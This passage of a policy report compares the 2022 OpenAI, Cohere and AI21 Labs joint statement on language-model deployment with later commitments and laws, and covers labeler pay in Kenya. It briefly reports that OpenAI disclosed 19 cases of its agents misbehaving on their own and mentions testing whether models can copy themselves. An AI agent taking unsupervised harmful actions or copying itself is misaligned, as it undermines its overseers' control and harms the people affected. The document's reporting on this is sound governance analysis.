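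OpenAI left the question blank, although it had been publishing reports on misuse since February 2024. *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (May 2024) described five campaigns run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, whose accounts OpenAI had closed. One Russian group had used OpenAI's models to fix the code of a Telegram bot and to write short political comments for it to post. OpenAI judged that none of the five had gained a significant audience through its models. By October 2025, OpenAI said it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks.

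Like OpenAI's March 2022 post, these reports contain useful lessons but don't show how much misuse the company missed. OpenAI also chooses which cases to publish.

OpenAI does publish some totals. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026. European law also requires the company to report on how it moderates content, which it did for 2025 in its *Transparency Report 2025*. OpenAI makes these disclosures more because of legislation than because of a voluntary norm.

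More recently, OpenAI has published cases of misbehaviour by its agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. It had published 19 by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The joint statement covers people who misuse a model and models that write harmful text, but not models that take harmful actions by themselves. Publishing the cases is still among the better evidence that OpenAI has followed the statement's advice to share lessons about safety.

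### The people who label text

In January 2023, TIME published Billy Perrigo's investigation, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour to Make ChatGPT Less Toxic*. Starting in November 2021, OpenAI had sent tens of thousands of text passages to Sama, a contractor whose workers in Kenya labelled them so that OpenAI could train a filter. Many passages described child sexual abuse, murder, suicide or torture in detail.

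Under its contracts, OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. The labelers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour, depending on seniority and performance. Sama disputed this, saying that they could earn up to $3.74 after tax and that the $12.50 also had to cover its other costs. Workers put the workload at 150 to 250 passages per nine-hour shift, while Sama put it at 70. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally.

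OpenAI replied that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. It added that it had understood that workers could have individual counselling and could opt out of any work without penalty.

Sama ended the work in early 2022, eight months ahead of schedule and some months before the joint statement appeared, so the episode did not breach the statement. The recommendation on labour may have come from this episode, since OpenAI had just used a vendor for this work when it called for "well-specified standards" and gave opting out as its example. The episode also shows that such a standard achieves little if nobody checks that it is met. OpenAI said in its defence that it believed its contractor offered an opt-out, and the public learned of the conditions from a journalist, not from any of the companies.

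Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's labelers were better off by 2025. The company wrote that human trainers supplied some of the data for o3, but it disclosed nothing about their pay, where they lived or how it protected them. Its code of conduct for suppliers forbids retaliation against people who raise concerns. A labeler at a vendor could in principle rely on that protection, but the code guarantees neither a wage nor the right to refuse a task.

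AI21 Labs gave a fuller answer. It gets new human-written data only from its own team in Israel, whose members earn between $60,000 and $150,000 depending on their role. Their jobs are very different from the one in Kenya, but the company listed no specific protections, so it is unclear whether they can decline disturbing material. AI21 Labs also uses outside organisations to help filter its data, but gave no details of their workers' conditions. Cohere met none of the index's labour criteria in 2023, the only year it took part. All of this evidence predates 2026.

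### The promised update

The three companies promised to update their recommendations but appear never to have done so. OpenAI's page still had the June 2022 text in August 2026, with no note of a revision, and AI21 Labs' copy had the original wording in April 2025.

In an update, the companies could have explained what a provider should do when it releases a model openly, as AI21 Labs now does, or what should replace review before launch. They could also have covered agents, since a content filter built to judge text may not catch an agent's mistakes.

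## Later agreements and laws on the same matters

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) gave a simple model of how company practices become law, in which companies try out their own measures, some of these become best practice, standards bodies draw on them, and legislators make the standards compulsory. The joint statement was an attempt to establish best practices, the second step in this model.

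Later agreements and laws address some of the same matters as the statement, but their drafters may have had the same ideas independently. A citation of the statement in a later text would be better evidence of influence than this overlap, though most of the known citations are by researchers.

### What researchers cited it for

In *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) wrote advice for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was preparing a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. They suggested that developers of general-purpose models decide which uses to forbid. They also noted OpenAI's recommendation to publish usage guidance, citing the joint statement without mentioning Cohere or AI21 Labs.

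This citation could plausibly have influenced policy. Barrett and colleagues explained that courts and insurers may treat NIST's guidance as a sign of due care, and that legislators sometimes turn such guidance into binding rules. But they cited the statement for only one of its seven recommendations, in a list of ideas for later versions of the framework. Their main examples were OpenAI's 2019 list of possible misuses of GPT-2 and its 2020 rules for GPT-3, so they could have given the same advice without the joint statement.

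Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Large Language Models*, cited the statement once, as a sign that the three companies wanted to understand what responsible development means. They went on to propose the independent checks that the statement lacks, at three levels:

- **Governance audits:** auditors examine the provider's procedures and records.
- **Model audits:** auditors test the model before release, for example for truthfulness and resistance to attack.
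- **Application audits:** auditors check each product built on the model, both before and after launch.

An application audit would include checking that a product's purpose is legal and fits the uses the provider intended. OpenAI's own reviewers once made similar checks.

A 2023 proposal for regulating the most powerful models listed the statement and internal standards from Google, Microsoft and Amazon among practices that developers could pilot and that might develop into national and international standards. It also warned that self-regulation alone would probably not be enough.

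Schuett and colleagues noted that AI companies "occasionally even propose best practices", as the joint statement did. They asked 51 experts, about half of them from leading AI companies, whether such companies should adopt each of 50 practices. Restricting the use of powerful models and monitoring how people use them each had 98% agreement. Fewer experts, 76%, agreed that companies should seriously consider API-only access. The researchers chose experts who already worked on AI safety and governance, so the results are weak evidence of opinion in the wider industry.

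None of the 50 practices concerned the people who label text. Respondents suggested additions, including disclosing labour practices and giving API access only to approved applications. OpenAI had stopped restricting access in this way two months earlier.

### Later voluntary agreements

In July 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI. The seven also included Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, which had endorsed the joint statement without promising to follow it. Cohere and seven other companies joined in September 2023 and Apple joined in July 2024, but AI21 Labs did not take part.

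Like the joint statement, the September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, covers testing, documentation and sharing lessons, but is more specific about testing. Companies promised "red-teaming", in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and agreed to draw on independent experts. They would test for bias and for whether a model could help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, help with cyberattacks, or copy itself.

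The companies made several promises that are not in the joint statement. They agreed to protect unreleased weights from theft, reward outsiders who report flaws, help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, and support AI that addresses problems such as climate change and cancer. They did not promise to enforce their usage rules, build diverse teams or treat labelers well, all of which are in the joint statement. The only workers mentioned in the later text are those who need training to benefit from AI.

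The September text also widened the promises about particular models to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best. The July version had covered only models more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4, so Cohere could have kept releasing models weaker than GPT-4 without having to test or report on them.

The companies that made the later commitments intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs had not described their joint statement as a step towards legislation.

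OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in July 2023. Their announcement, published by Google as *Frontier Model Forum*, promised safety research, shared best practices and secure ways to exchange information about risks. The Forum had its own funding and executive board, so it could keep revising its advice, whereas OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs apparently never revised their joint statement.

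Membership of the Frontier Model Forum was open only to organisations that develop and deploy "frontier" models, defined as more capable than the most advanced existing ones. This may explain why Cohere and AI21 Labs were not among the founders. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The founders did not say that anyone would inspect members' conduct.

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, drafted *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* with all three groups and invited public comments until January 2024. This more open process was closer to the one Percy Liang had asked for when he endorsed the joint statement.

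The guidance has 22 guidelines, and which of them apply depends on how capable a model is and how its developer releases it. It also covers open release, which the joint statement had barely addressed. Under one guideline, developers should source all labour responsibly, including that of people who label data or check a model's output. This is the closest match among the later agreements to the joint statement's recommendation on labour.

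The Forum's founders said they wanted to support the Partnership on AI's work, and a checklist from the Partnership on AI (2024) recommended the Forum as a source of help in assessing new risks. Neither the Forum's announcement nor the 2023 guidance mentions the joint statement. OpenAI may have brought ideas from the statement to the Forum, but no published evidence shows that it did.

The most recent agreement is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), six countries and ten companies signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Google, which had endorsed the 2022 joint statement, did not sign. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common risk limits.

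| | Who joined | What it covers | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Joint statement (2022)** | OpenAI, Cohere, AI21 Labs | Misuse, unintended harm, consultation, labour | Nobody |
| **White House commitments (2023)** | 16 companies, including OpenAI and Cohere | Testing, security, public reporting | Nobody |
| **Frontier Model Forum (2023)** | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft; later Amazon and Meta | Research, best practices, information sharing | Nobody named |
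| **Partnership on AI guidance (2023)** | Any developer may use it | 22 guidelines, including one on labour | Nobody; public reporting planned |
| **Paris Call (2026)** | Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI | Outside testing, incident alerts | Outside testers, "where appropriate" |

### Did companies keep the White House commitments?

The study by Wang and colleagues is the closest systematic test of such promises. Two researchers separately scored each of the 16 companies on all 30 questions. They agreed on 76% of the 480 pairs of scores, and the whole team settled the rest. Vague wording in the commitments was a major cause of disagreement.

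OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points. It missed points on reporting its model's limitations and appropriate uses, although the joint statement, published two and a half years before the study's cut-off date, had recommended documenting weaknesses.

Cohere scored 43%, or 13 points, against an average of 53%. Seven of those points went to almost every company. Four of the seven were for marking AI-generated sound and images, which many companies got automatically because they made no models that generate either. The other three were for reporting what a model can do, reporting inappropriate uses, and belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Cohere got no points for protecting its model weights, but neither did ten other companies, and some may have had good reason not to disclose their security measures.

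Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the rest. This is weak evidence that joining the Forum makes a company more careful, because the members include some of the largest companies in the study and the researchers awarded one of the points largely for membership.

The July 2023 signatories also scored higher than the September group, averaging 69% against 45%. Wang and colleagues suspected that the first group's business practices already matched the commitments more closely. If so, the group's scores partly reflect what the companies were doing before they signed. OpenAI likewise had usage rules, content filters and application review before it signed the joint statement, so its conduct is hard to credit to the statement.

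### Which recommendations have become law

The European Union's AI Act has the widest reach of the new laws. Since August 2025 it has required providers of general-purpose AI models, which include large language models, to keep technical documentation and to explain their models' capabilities and limits to businesses that build on them. Providers of most free and open-source models are exempt from these requirements.

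Stricter rules cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers must test these models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to comply.

In the United States, three states have passed laws aimed mainly at the largest AI developers. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will follow at the start of 2027. According to The Payper's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks in New York and report critical incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days for these reports. The three laws clearly apply to OpenAI, but probably not to AI21 Labs.

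The closest legal counterparts to the seven recommendations are:

| Recommendation | Closest legal duty |
|---|---|
| **Publish usage guidelines** | EU: give business customers the acceptable use policy. California: publish general restrictions on use |
| **Enforce them** | No general duty |
| **Test models and reduce harm** | EU: test models with systemic risk. The three states: publish a safety framework |
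| **Document weaknesses** | EU: explain a model's limits to business customers |
| **Build diverse teams and seek broad input** | None |
| **Disclose lessons about safety and misuse** | EU and the three states: report serious incidents to the authorities |
| **Treat labelers with respect** | None |

The joint statement and the AI Act match most closely on documentation. VentureBeat guessed in 2022 that the companies were preparing early for the Act, but this match is weak evidence for that because European product laws routinely require documentation.

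The AI Act also goes further than the joint statement on one kind of misuse. The three companies asked providers to prohibit customers from classifying people by protected characteristics. The Act bans systems that use biometric data, such as faces, to infer a person's race, religion or sexual orientation, with narrow exceptions. A company that builds such a system breaks the law even if its model provider has no rule against it.

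In other respects the laws are narrower. California's law concerns catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The joint statement covers spam and biased answers, which fall well below that threshold. Incident reports also go first to governments, so other providers may not learn from them as they would from a published account.

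Illinois's law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large developers' compliance, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These audits will be closer to the governance audits that Mökander and colleagues proposed than to anything in the joint statement.

The recommendation on diverse teams appears in the AI Act only as a suggested subject for voluntary codes of conduct. None of the four laws has an equivalent to the recommendation on labour. California protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a labeler at an outside vendor would not qualify. None of these laws gives that worker the right to refuse a disturbing task.
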